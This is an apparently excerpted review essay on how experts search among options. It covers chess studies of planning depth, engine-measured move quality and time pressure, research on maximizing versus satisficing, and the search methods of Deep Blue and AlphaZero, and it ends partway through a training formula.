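Chassy and Gobet measured knowledge of chess openings, which is easier to observe. They recorded how long each of 76,562 games from 2008 followed known opening sequences. From this and estimates of how many sensible moves each position offers, they concluded that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They described this knowledge as compiled search, because it condenses decades of analysis by many people into a form that one person can learn. A master may play a memorized opening move without examining any of the alternatives that other players have already examined thoroughly.

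This fits the simple model in which an expert's three options beat a novice's hundred, and it supports the warning that such an advantage depends on the kind of problem. In an experiment that Chassy and Gobet recount, players solved problems much better when the positions came from openings they specialized in. Working outside those openings lowered their performance by about 200 Elo points, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master. Strong players can also miss good options because a familiar one comes to mind first. In positions with two ways to force checkmate, masters usually chose the familiar sequence over a shorter one. Both sequences win, but the same habit could hurt players when the familiar move is worse.

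Recognizing patterns can both increase and reduce search. Gobet argued that when a pattern suggests a whole sequence of moves, a player can follow it mentally with little effort and so look further ahead. When the player can also judge from the pattern who is winning, there is less need to look ahead. If players learn sequences first and judgements later, this would explain why search sometimes increases up to master level and then declines.

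### Inferring search from moves

Think-aloud studies depend on what players can put into words. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a method that needs only the moves people make. Their game resembles tic-tac-toe on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. It is simple to learn but has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, so players have plenty of room to improve.

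The researchers built a computer model that chooses a move as follows:

1. It scores a position by adding up points for simple features, such as pieces near the centre or three in a row with the fourth square empty.
2. It scores the result of every legal move and discards moves that look much worse than the best one.
3. It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and repeats the scoring and discarding at the end of that line.
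4. After each round it has a fixed chance of stopping. When it stops, it plays the move with the best value.

The model also makes human-like mistakes. Its scores contain random errors, and before each move it overlooks some of the features on the board.

The researchers chose the settings that best predicted each person's moves. A person who often plays moves that make sense only to someone who has seen a threat several moves away will tend to get settings that produce more search. Planning depth, or how many moves ahead a player looks, is the length of the best line in the fitted model's search. In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting. It also predicted, to a moderate degree, how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at, so it probably reflects something about how they think.

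Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions over several days. They gained 90 Elo points on average, and their planning depth increased by about one move. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, meaning that players overlooked fewer features. Players also judged the value of each feature slightly less accurately, which lowered their ratings by about seven points. These changes add up to about 75 points, so the model does not explain all of the improvement. Players moved faster in later sessions, so taking longer does not explain why they planned further ahead.

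The researchers found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Over those games, the users came to plan a little less than one move deeper and lapsed less often. They also got better at judging features, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

The model can therefore link experience to deeper search in a game where chess-style knowledge matters little. Van Opheusden and colleagues expected knowledge to matter more in chess, which has many important features that beginners miss. They also saw recognition and search as connected, because someone who takes in the important features faster can examine more positions in the same time. In a memory test, experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that mattered in the game.

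In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, with the limit changing at random from game to game. With 20 seconds they planned about 0.6 moves deeper than with 5, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. The researchers had not predicted the extra lapses, and with only 30 players they could have missed a small improvement in play. Still, the result gives reason not to treat planning depth as a measure of how well someone plays.

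### People new to a game

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people with no experience of a game. They invented variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, and 302 people played one another in 40 of them, plus tic-tac-toe. Nobody played the same game twice. They compared the players' moves with the predictions of three models. The first looked one move ahead and favoured moves that advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. The second looked about five moves ahead, much like the model that van Opheusden and colleagues had fitted to experienced players, and the third moved at random.

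The one-move model described play best in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on unusual games in which completing a line means losing. The five-move model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so its poorer fit cannot be due to depth alone. Collins and colleagues also compared models that searched to different depths. Searching one move ahead fitted best early and midway through a game, while deeper models did about as well near the end, when few moves remain to consider.

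People who have never played a game seem to look barely ahead, while people with a few hours' practice look several moves ahead. The two studies used different games and models, so the difference between their estimates of one move and five does not measure how much anyone learned. The results are still evidence against the idea that beginners search widely and deeply until knowledge allows them to search less. Beginners in these games were also selective, examining very few of the possible lines of play.

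### What the counts miss

People cannot report every mental process behind a choice. Chassy and Gobet note that chunks are not open to conscious inspection, so a master who rejects a move at a glance may never mention it. Players in Gobet's records mentioned about three first moves, but they may have noticed more. Thinking aloud may also slow players down or change what they attend to.

Fitted models avoid these problems but depend on their assumptions. If players recognize patterns that are missing from the model, some of the look-ahead it measures may actually be recognition. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested many alternative versions, and planning depth increased with experience in all the main ones. They could not rule out every missing pattern, however. The absolute figures are less certain than the differences between players. The model's estimates of four to six moves are higher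 than players report, partly because the model stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version with a more sensible stopping rule gave lower estimates, though more experienced players still planned further ahead.

Even with these uncertainties, the evidence supports the claim that experts skip most of their options. Campitelli's grandmaster examined 487 positions, about one for every 3,000 end positions in a complete search four moves ahead from a typical chess position. But the evidence does not support the claim that experts search less than other people. Experts often look further ahead than weaker players, and on difficult positions they may examine several times as many possibilities.

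The evidence that experts stop at something good enough is weaker, because none of these researchers measured a player's aspiration level. Gobet's masters used 11 of their 30 minutes on average, whereas Campitelli's grandmaster and international master used all 30 on every position. Those two players may have set their standard by weighing the benefit of more search against the time and effort, and kept thinking because it seemed worthwhile. They may equally have had a fixed standard that was harder to meet in difficult positions.

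None of these counts measures how hard a player pushes towards winning. Gobet's masters and Class A players mentioned about the same number of positions, but the masters' moves scored twice as high on his scale of quality. When he controlled for the number of positions and the depth of search, a player's Elo rating still helped to predict the quality of the chosen move. In one of Campitelli's positions, the grandmaster examined 310 positions and chose a move that Campitelli graded 3 out of 5, while the Class B player examined 90 and chose one that he graded 4. A single position is weak evidence about either player, and the grades are also open to question because Campitelli based them on published analysis and his own knowledge of chess. His rating was about 2200, which made him a weaker player than the grandmaster he was grading.

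## Engine-scored games and time-limit experiments: how good experts' choices are

Researchers no longer need to grade chess moves by hand, as Campitelli did. They can use a chess engine, or chess-playing program, and compare the position after the engine's best move with the position after the move the player chose. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, write the loss as

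loss = Eval(s*) − Eval(s_m)

Here Eval is the engine's estimate of the player's advantage, s* is the position after the best move, and s_m is the position after the player's move. Eval is measured in units roughly equal to the value of one extra pawn, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a unit. If White would be 0.80 pawns ahead after the best move but is only 0.55 ahead after the move played, that move loses 25 centipawns.

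The engine's top move may not be the best possible move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) require only that the engine be so much stronger than the players that it is "relatively omniscient".

### Small losses and large differences in strength

Regan and Haworth fitted a statistical model to tournament games and found a smooth relationship between the quality of players' moves and their Elo ratings. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) used the model to estimate the average loss per move at each rating. The model first uses a group's games to estimate how well the players tell good moves from slightly worse ones and how often they make bad mistakes. It then projects their losses on a fixed set of positions from world championship games, so that every group is compared on the same positions.

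Regan also scaled the losses, because a given difference matters less to people when one side is far ahead. Falling from three pawns ahead to two counts as a loss of 0.29 scaled pawns, while falling from one pawn ahead to level counts as 0.69. Scaling barely changes small losses in level positions.

| Elo rating | Average loss per move, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.057 |
| 2600 | 0.062 |
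| 2500 | 0.069 |
| 2400 | 0.075 |
| 2300 | 0.084 |
| 2200 | 0.088 |

A 2700-rated player loses about three hundredths of a pawn less per move than a 2200-rated player. This small difference adds up to nearly a pawn over the 30 or so important decisions Regan expects in a game. The Elo scale predicts that the stronger player will score about 95% against the weaker one.

The method works well on large samples. In the strongest tournaments from 1996 to early 2012, the players' average rating was 2760, and Regan's estimate from about 52,000 of their moves was 2742. Estimates for single tournaments sometimes differed from the players' ratings by more than 100 points.

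Even the best human players are much weaker than top chess engines. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, give a rating of about 3544 for the engine Stockfish 14 and 2856 for Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would be expected to score about 2% of the points against the engine, but they come from separate rating lists, so this is only a rough guide.

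Nobody knows how far either is from perfect play. In Regan's formula, a player whose moves never lost any value would have a rating of 3571. He thought a ceiling just under 3600 was reasonable, because if a 2800-rated player drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, that opponent's rating would be about 3600. But zero loss in his data means only that a player's moves agreed perfectly with those of an older engine, Rybka 3, searching to a limited depth. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) already puts Stockfish at roughly 3600.

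Grandmasters' moves are therefore extremely good compared with other people's and with random legal moves, but the best attainable play is clearly better.

### What an engine's score leaves out

An engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will play very strongly afterwards, which people cannot always do. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines positions that engines rate as level but from which one side does better in human games. Players on the worse side thought for a long time on 12.0% of occasions, compared with 5.3% for players on the better side. A move that loses nothing according to the engine can therefore leave a person with a harder game, and a slightly inferior move may be the best practical choice if the opponent will struggle to answer it. The engine's score is a proxy for the chance of beating a human opponent, though a good one when averaged over thousands of moves.

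Players can also match an engine's results without choosing the same moves. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from professional games. For each position, they had an engine of roughly human strength choose a move, then used a much stronger engine to score both that move and the human's. In complex positions, professionals departed from the weaker engine's choices more often, but their moves were not systematically worse. Their departures tended to be improvements when they were behind and mistakes when they were ahead. Strittmatter and colleagues think intuition and experience explain some of the differences, which fits the evidence that people and programs reach similar strength by different kinds of search.

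### Less time to think

If experts owed their results mainly to long calculation, they should play much worse with less time to think. Calderwood and colleagues (1988) ran an early test comparing fast games with normal ones, but it relied on two grandmasters' subjective grades of the moves, which did not separate masters from Class B players even in normal games.

Gobet and Simon (1996) instead studied Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in matches against four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him much less time for each move. Gobet later added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and reported a median performance of 2682, the rating of a player who would be expected to get Kasparov's typical results. His official rating was 2740 in 1986 and rose in later years, so playing simultaneously weakened his results somewhat,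 but he still performed like a strong grandmaster. His results also varied considerably, and the middle half spanned about 200 points.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used an engine to compare how the same top grandmasters played in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco and allowed less than 30 seconds per move on average, while the slow games allowed about three minutes. In some of the fast games, the players could not see the board. Chabris and Hearst counted blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice.

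| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Slow | 5.02 |
| Fast | 6.85 |
| Fast, without sight of the board | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst called the decline from slow to fast games substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon's theory allowed. Gobet replied that the same result could sound large or small, since blunders rose by 36.5% but only by about two per thousand moves. He argued that if search were the key to grandmasters' skill, a sixfold cut in thinking time should have done more harm. This argument depends on how much harm to expect, and Gobet acknowledged that neither side had an estimate. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that, in his view, decide more games at the top level.

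Regan's method avoids part of this problem because it counts small errors and expresses the loss on the Elo scale. His *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) reports preliminary results for the Melody Amber tournaments, the same Monaco series. Players there had about a quarter of the usual time, and the quality of their moves fell by 200 to 210 Elo points. A player who dropped that far would expect to score only about a quarter of the points against someone still playing at the original level. But a player rated 2750 would still play like a grandmaster rated 2550.

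Playing strength falls faster as time runs short. At the World Rapid Championships, where players started with 15 minutes instead of 25, Regan measured a drop of 280 to 290 points. He thought it plausible that cutting the normal time by 25% to 30% would lower ratings by only about 30 points. The effect may also vary by player. Carlsen's moves in the fast games that decided the 2018 world championship rated 2945, higher than in the slow games before them, but this estimate is based on three games and has a margin of error of 190 points.

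Both experts and novices tend to choose better moves when they have longer to think, according to the review of earlier work in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025). The studies listed there include Burns (2004) and Moxley and colleagues (2012).

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) compares players of different strengths in online games that gave each side three minutes in total. It uses positions with so few pieces left that computers have solved them completely, so the players' moves can be compared with the best possible ones. Extra seconds reduced the blunder rate by a larger proportion for higher-rated players. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which experts have little use for calculation because they recognize the right move at once. However, a small increase in the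 difficulty of the position, meaning how easy it was to go wrong, affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in available time.

Players' moves can get much worse when they are about to run out of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes programs trained to imitate human moves. In positions where the human player was desperately short of time, a program without clock information chose moves that lost, on average, about 15 centipawns less than the human moves. A version that used the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average. The difference suggests that online players in severe time trouble lose roughly 15 extra centipawns per move because of it.

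### When players choose to think longer

In these comparisons, the rules of the game limited how long people could think. Players also decide how to divide their time between moves, and those decisions give some evidence about why they stop searching.

Russek and colleagues analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move after looking one move ahead and again after looking about 15 moves ahead. They calculated how much the deeper search improved the player's chance of winning. In one example, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best at first, but a deeper search shows that it allows a winning attack. Thinking is therefore valuable in that position, but it adds nothing in positions where both searches lead to the same move.

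In all 11 time formats, players took longer on a move when deeper search was worth more. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer when deeper search would add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it would add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, though Russek and colleagues call the effect of rating modest.

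Players cannot know in advance what a deeper search will reveal. Russek and colleagues therefore built a second measure, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their values are uncertain. It predicted thinking time better than the first measure did. Players took longer over such positions even when the move that looked best at first turned out to be best.

Players with more time on the clock thought longer and responded more strongly to the value of deeper search. This suggests that their standard for stopping depends on what they would lose by searching further. With a fixed standard, they would have no reason to think longer just because they had more time, unless time was about to run out. Russek and colleagues also measured how much a player's chance of winning falls as time is used up, and worked out how much time each improvement would be worth. Players' thinking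 times followed the same general pattern.

An efficient player would speed up steadily as the clock ran down, but people played fast at the start, slowed down in the middle and sped up again at the end. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may follow a rule of thumb for each time format instead of working out at every move whether to keep thinking. Such a rule still makes them search harder when time is less scarce, just as they would if they stopped searching once further search was no longer worth the time.

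Sunde and colleagues found what may look like the opposite in about 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500. They left out the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought went with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's best move. The figure was still 1.6 points after they allowed for the difficulty of the position and the time remaining.

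Slow moves can be worse than fast ones even when thinking improves them, because players may think longer about harder positions. Suppose a player finds the best move in 80% of easy positions after one minute, but in hard positions would find it 30% of the time at a glance and 50% of the time after ten minutes. Sunde and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which people decide quickly when the answer becomes clear early. Their measures of difficulty cannot capture everything that makes a position hard for a particular player. They also found that, among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were slightly better.

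The time-limit experiments give better evidence about the effect of thinking, because players did not choose the limits in response to the position. The experiments show that experts' first ideas are very good and that more thought improves on them, with most of the benefit coming early.

### When a familiar move hides a better one

Strong first ideas can also keep masters from finding better ones, as when they choose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured this effect in *Inflexibility of experts* with a position that contains two forced checkmates. One takes White five moves and uses a pattern that every young player learns. The other takes only three but is less familiar. The 34 experts in the study had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw a nearly identical position in which a black bishop had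 been moved to rule out the familiar mate.

| Level | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar checkmate was available, masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Across skill levels, the familiar answer lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations (roughly 600 Elo points) weaker. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

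Every expert noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find it searched for about eight or nine seconds, as long as those who succeeded, so Bilalić and colleagues rule out lack of effort as the reason they failed.

Some players may still have missed the shorter mate because they stopped early. When the familiar mate was gone, masters needed 44 seconds on average to find the shorter one, and candidate masters needed two minutes, so more of them might have found it the first time if they had searched that long. They may have stopped because they thought there was probably nothing left to find. When Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts, they guessed that 74% of masters would find the shorter one, about four times the true figure. A player can weigh the effort of further search sensibly and still stop too soon after misjudging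 what it might reveal.

A second experiment used positions in which the familiar move was good but the alternative was better. In one position, a knight move wins a rook for a less valuable piece, while a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. Players had five minutes to find the best move. Across four such problems, grandmasters and international masters found it an average of 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players, who saw versions without the familiar option, scored 91%, 66% and 47%. In positions like these, searching selectively could lead experts to miss a better result.

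In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in a particular opening, who knew that a standard plan fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. The test position had the bishop on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Most of the players mentioned the right plan and then dismissed it. Four of the five grandmasters went back to it and found that it worked, but none of the seven weaker players did.

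The researchers chose these positions to mislead players, so the results do not show how often familiar ideas mislead experts in ordinary games. The small average losses in Regan's data suggest that such mistakes are too rare to ruin grandmasters' play. The grandmasters' success also shows that search can improve on recognition. In the first experiment, all six saw the familiar mate first, and half of them found the shorter one within about seven more seconds.

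An exhaustive search would have found the shorter mate regardless of which mate looked familiar. That mate takes five moves, counting both sides' moves. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a complete search to that depth covers about 50 million end positions. Sunde and colleagues note that engines on ordinary computers examine 10 to 100 million positions per second, so a program could check every line in less time than the masters spent looking for a shorter win.

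## Surveys and choice tasks: wanting the best versus searching widely

Nearly all tournament chess players want to win, so we can learn little from their games about how much people differ in wanting the best. When people choose a job or something to watch on television, some seem to care much more than others about getting the best option, and some look at many more options. Psychologists have studied these differences mostly with questionnaires, and the first widely used one combined both tendencies in a single score.

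### The Maximization Scale

Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, turned Simon's idea of satisficing into a personality trait. They proposed that some people are satisficers, while others are "maximizers", who want the best possible result. Their Maximization Scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). A person's score is their average rating.

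Schwartz and colleagues analysed which answers tended to go together and found three groups of statements:

| Group | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for alternatives | 6 | Checking other radio stations even when fairly satisfied with the current one |
| Difficulty in deciding | 4 | Finding it hard to shop for a friend's gift |
| High standards | 3 | Never settling for second best |

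One of the three statements about standards is really about search, because it describes trying to imagine every other possibility when faced with a choice, so only two are about standards alone. Someone who agreed completely with those two and disagreed completely with the other 11 would score 1.9 and count as a strong satisficer. Someone who gave the opposite answers would score 6.1 and count as a strong maximizer, despite being happy to settle for second best.

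Schwartz and colleagues gave the scale to 1,747 people, including students, health workers, travellers at a train station and potential jurors. People with higher scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Schwartz and colleagues used only the total score, so these results do not show whether unhappiness is linked to wanting the best, searching widely or finding decisions hard.

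### Higher salaries and lower satisfaction

Schwartz and colleagues suggested that maximizers might get better results even though they feel worse about them. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) tested this in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* with 548 students, mostly in their final year, at 11 colleges and universities. The students rated 11 of the scale's statements in November 2001, as they began looking for jobs, and answered further questions in February and May.

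Students in the higher-scoring half (the maximizers) took jobs that paid $44,515 on average, 20% more than the $37,085 average for the lower-scoring half (the satisficers). But the maximizers rated their job satisfaction at 7.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.58 for the satisficers. The salary analysis covers only about 125 students, because many had dropped out of the study or had not yet accepted a job by May. Salaries also varied a lot within each half. If salaries followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen maximizer would earn more than a randomly chosen satisficer about 65% of the time.

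Part of the salary difference arose because high scorers were more likely to be men and to attend top-ranked universities, and both groups earned more. After Iyengar and colleagues controlled for these factors and for grades, age and subject, each extra point on the nine-point maximizing scale was still associated with about $2,630 more in salary.

Maximizers' higher pay does not seem to come from having more options. At universities outside the top 15, maximizers typically planned to apply for 20 jobs and satisficers for 10, but at the top 15 both planned to apply for 30. Maximizers did not get significantly more interviews or offers. They did rely more on careers services, company rankings, family advice and comparisons with other students, and this accounted for part of the difference in pay. Perhaps these sources helped by turning up better-paid jobs to apply for. Maximizers may also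 have cared more about pay and given up other things for it. Salary is only a proxy for the quality of a job, and Iyengar and colleagues did not measure working conditions or prospects for promotion.

Maximizers were less satisfied even after controlling for salary. Their dissatisfaction was associated with fantasizing about jobs they were not pursuing and wishing they had pursued more options. As with the original scale, the total score cannot show whether wanting the best or searching widely was responsible for the pay or the dissatisfaction. The study also compares students only with one another, so it does not show how close anyone came to the best job they could have got.

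### Separating the goal from the search

Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) created a new questionnaire, the Maximizing Tendency Scale, which left out the statements about difficulty and focused on wanting the best. People with high scores reported more regret but were no less satisfied with their lives, according to Cheek and Schwartz (2016) in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*. This suggested that wanting the best was not what made maximizers unhappy.

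In *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011) gave both questionnaires to students at Ohio State University and scored the three parts of the original scale separately. Among about 540 students, high standards correlated only weakly with searching for alternatives (0.17) and almost not at all with difficulty in deciding (0.06).

Rim and colleagues also observed how much people searched. In their experiment, 124 students saw pairs of card decks on a screen, without knowing how many points either deck would give. They could turn over as many cards as they liked before choosing one deck to play for points, and the top scorers would win $50. The table shows how the questionnaire scores correlated with the number of cards drawn and, for other students, with what they reported about themselves.

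| | Searching for alternatives | Difficulty in deciding | High standards | Maximizing Tendency Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Confidence in one's abilities | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Putting off decisions | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Cards drawn before choosing | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.05 |

Students who described themselves as searchers drew more cards, while those who said they wanted the best drew about as many as anyone else. The link between self-described searching and cards drawn was modest, with a correlation of 0.32 that accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the number drawn. The students filled in the questionnaires after playing, so the game may have influenced their answers. Rim and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores with the number of cards drawn, not with the points won, so the experiment does not show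 whether the extra search won more points.

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from this separation. Rim and colleagues argued that high standards are not part of maximizing, while Dalal and colleagues (2015) argued that maximizing consists only of high standards. Cheek and Schwartz reviewed 11 published measures and proposed keeping two components, the goal of choosing the best and the strategy of seeking out and comparing alternatives. They treated regret and difficulty in deciding as possible causes or effects of maximizing.

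Cheek and Schwartz also distinguished wanting the best from having high standards. A satisficer with high standards, like Schmidtz's would-be millionaire, stops after meeting them, while someone who wants the best may keep looking.

In their definition, a maximizer must both want the best and search widely for it. A shopper who wants the best washing machine and buys the one a consumer magazine rates highest is therefore not a maximizer. This shopper may well still end up with one of the best machines available, because the magazine's testers have already done the searching. A chess master who plays a memorized opening move similarly benefits from other people's search.

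Neither component is the same as outcome maximization, because a person can want the best and search for it at length without finding it. Cheek and Schwartz came closest with "maximization ability", which is how feasible it is for a person to find the best option given their skill, the number of options and the time available. They recommended that researchers study it, but none of the 11 questionnaires measures it.

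Hughes and Scholer (2017), in *When Wanting the Best Goes Right or Wrong*, used the same distinction to study why some maximizers feel worse than others. They compared two kinds of motivation, promotion focus (a concern with making gains) and assessment (a concern with comparing options critically). People high in either tended to want the best, but only assessment was associated with searching for alternatives. Hughes's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive and Maladaptive Maximizing*, describes a study in which people high in assessment became more frustrated during a decision task. Their search strategy, but not their high standards, helped to explain this frustration.

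Another study in the thesis suggests that part of the problem is going back to options one has already dismissed. If so, viewing twenty flats once each may be less frustrating than viewing five and repeatedly reconsidering them. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017), Hughes said that being thorough about important decisions is not a bad thing, but being equally thorough about lunch could be a problem. *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) reports five more studies, of 1,479 people in total, in which wanting the best and searching widely again predicted opposite experiences of choosing.

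### Whether the combination matters

If a maximizer is someone who both wants the best and searches widely, the combination might have an effect that neither has alone, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, searching widely might make people indecisive only if they also want the best.

Two conference posters report tests of this idea. In *Who are Maximizers, Really?*, Sassaman and Dalal (2018) looked for interactions in data from 81 students, with outcomes including how long the students searched and how much information they examined. The researchers then wrote a new questionnaire about search and gave it to 253 students. They found no significant interaction in either group. The smaller study could easily have missed one, because a sample of 81 has only about an 80% chance of detecting even a correlation of 0.3.

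Dowden, Dalal and Sassaman, in *Understanding the Construct Maximizing*, tested 26 interactions in two further groups of students. Five were significant, but only two of these took the form the theory predicts. They found more support, in nine of 20 tests, for the idea that high standards lead people to search more and that the search then affects other outcomes. However, they measured search with questionnaires, and in Rim and colleagues' card experiment, people with high standards did not search noticeably more.

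The goal of wanting the best and the strategy of searching widely can be different things, and each can matter, even if they don't interact. Suppose that wanting the best raises someone's salary by $2,000 and searching widely raises it by $3,000. With no interaction, a person who does both would earn $5,000 more. The posters are therefore evidence against a special effect of combining the two, but they are consistent with the evidence that the two are separate tendencies.

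### Choices with a measurable result

Most of this research relies on self-reports, and most of the outcomes it measures are feelings such as satisfaction and regret. People who say they never settle for second best may still choose badly, and a choice that someone regrets may have been the best one available. To find out how search relates to results, researchers need tasks in which they can score people's choices.

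Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, gave 80 students 40 choices between a certain and a risky amount of imaginary money. One choice is between $100 for sure and a 75% chance of $200. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff over many repetitions, here 0.75 × $200 = $150, so someone who wants the most money on average should take the gamble. After each choice, the students reported what they had been thinking.

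The students picked the option with the higher expected value 72% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Those with high scores on a test of working memory did so 79% of the time, and those with low scores 70%. Students who were better at understanding probabilities, or at resisting a tempting wrong answer, also tended to pick that option more often.

Only three students reported calculating or estimating expected values nearly every time they made a choice. The others mentioned simpler considerations, such as a low probability, one prize being much larger than another, or not having the money they stood to lose. Expected value predicted many of the students' choices without describing how they made them, much as Friedman's formulas were supposed to predict a billiard player's shots.

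Simple thinking could still be extensive. Not counting calculations of expected value, the quarter of students who chose closest to expected value mentioned about 1.8 considerations per choice, while the quarter who chose furthest from it mentioned 0.9. Once Cokely and Kelley accounted for the number of considerations, the ability tests no longer helped to predict the choices. This is a correlation, and some students may have been better at remembering and describing their thoughts. Each choice had only two options, so the better choosers examined the same options more thoroughly rather than looking at more of them.

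Some students may not have been trying to maximize expected value. A cautious person could reasonably prefer a certain $100 to a gamble worth $150 on average. If more able students merely had a different taste for risk, their choices would not be better than other students'. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, favours the explanation that more able people make fewer mistakes.

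Cokely and Kelley warned against concluding that better decision makers always search more. Skilled people often search less when that gives them an advantage, and in more complicated choices they may know which considerations to ignore. When students chose between two simple gambles, there was little to ignore, and those who did best had usually thought of one more consideration before choosing.

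## Game-playing programs: strength with search varied or removed

In Cokely and Kelley's study, the students who chose better thought of more considerations, but they also differed from the other students in ability, so it is hard to tell how much the extra thought helped. Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can let the same program examine a hundred positions per move or a million without changing anything else, including its objective of winning the game.

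### Fewer positions, stronger play

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play chess. His Type A programs search all lines more or less uniformly, while Type B programs follow only the promising ones (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*).

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, searched every line to a certain depth and some lines further. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the program averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. At that speed, it could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes. With methods such as alpha-beta pruning, this was enough to search every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting both sides' moves. Its designers gave up about two moves of uniform depth so that it could follow forcing lines further,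 because they had noticed that strong human players calculate some lines more deeply than any uniform search could reach.

An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. After the match, the team decided that the machine searched well enough and spent most of the next year improving how it scored positions. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so the 1996 and 1997 matches do not show how much of the improvement came from better scoring.

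AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Stockfish, the winner of a leading computer chess championship in 2016, while examining far fewer positions. In a 100-game match described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In a longer test of 1,000 games, described in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it won 155 and lost six while examining about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

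AlphaZero searched fewer positions than Stockfish, but it ran on four specialized chips and did far more arithmetic for each position, so it did not do less computing. It also searched much more than any person does. At 80,000 positions per second, it searched 4.8 million in one minute, the time allowed per move. That is about ten thousand times as many as Campitelli's grandmaster examined in his longest search.

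### How a network proposes and judges moves

AlphaZero decides where to search with a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. For each position the network produces two outputs. One is a policy, which gives every legal move a probability according to how promising it looks. The other is a value, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Programmers often speak of a policy network and a value network, although AlphaZero combines them in one. The two outputs guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

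1. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves. It favours moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, or have had few visits.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value and proposes moves from there.
3. The program adds this value to the running average for each move along the line.
4. After many of these simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

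This is selective search, with the policy responsible for candidate generation. The policy in turn learns from the search. AlphaZero started with random play and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It played games against itself, and training adjusted the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

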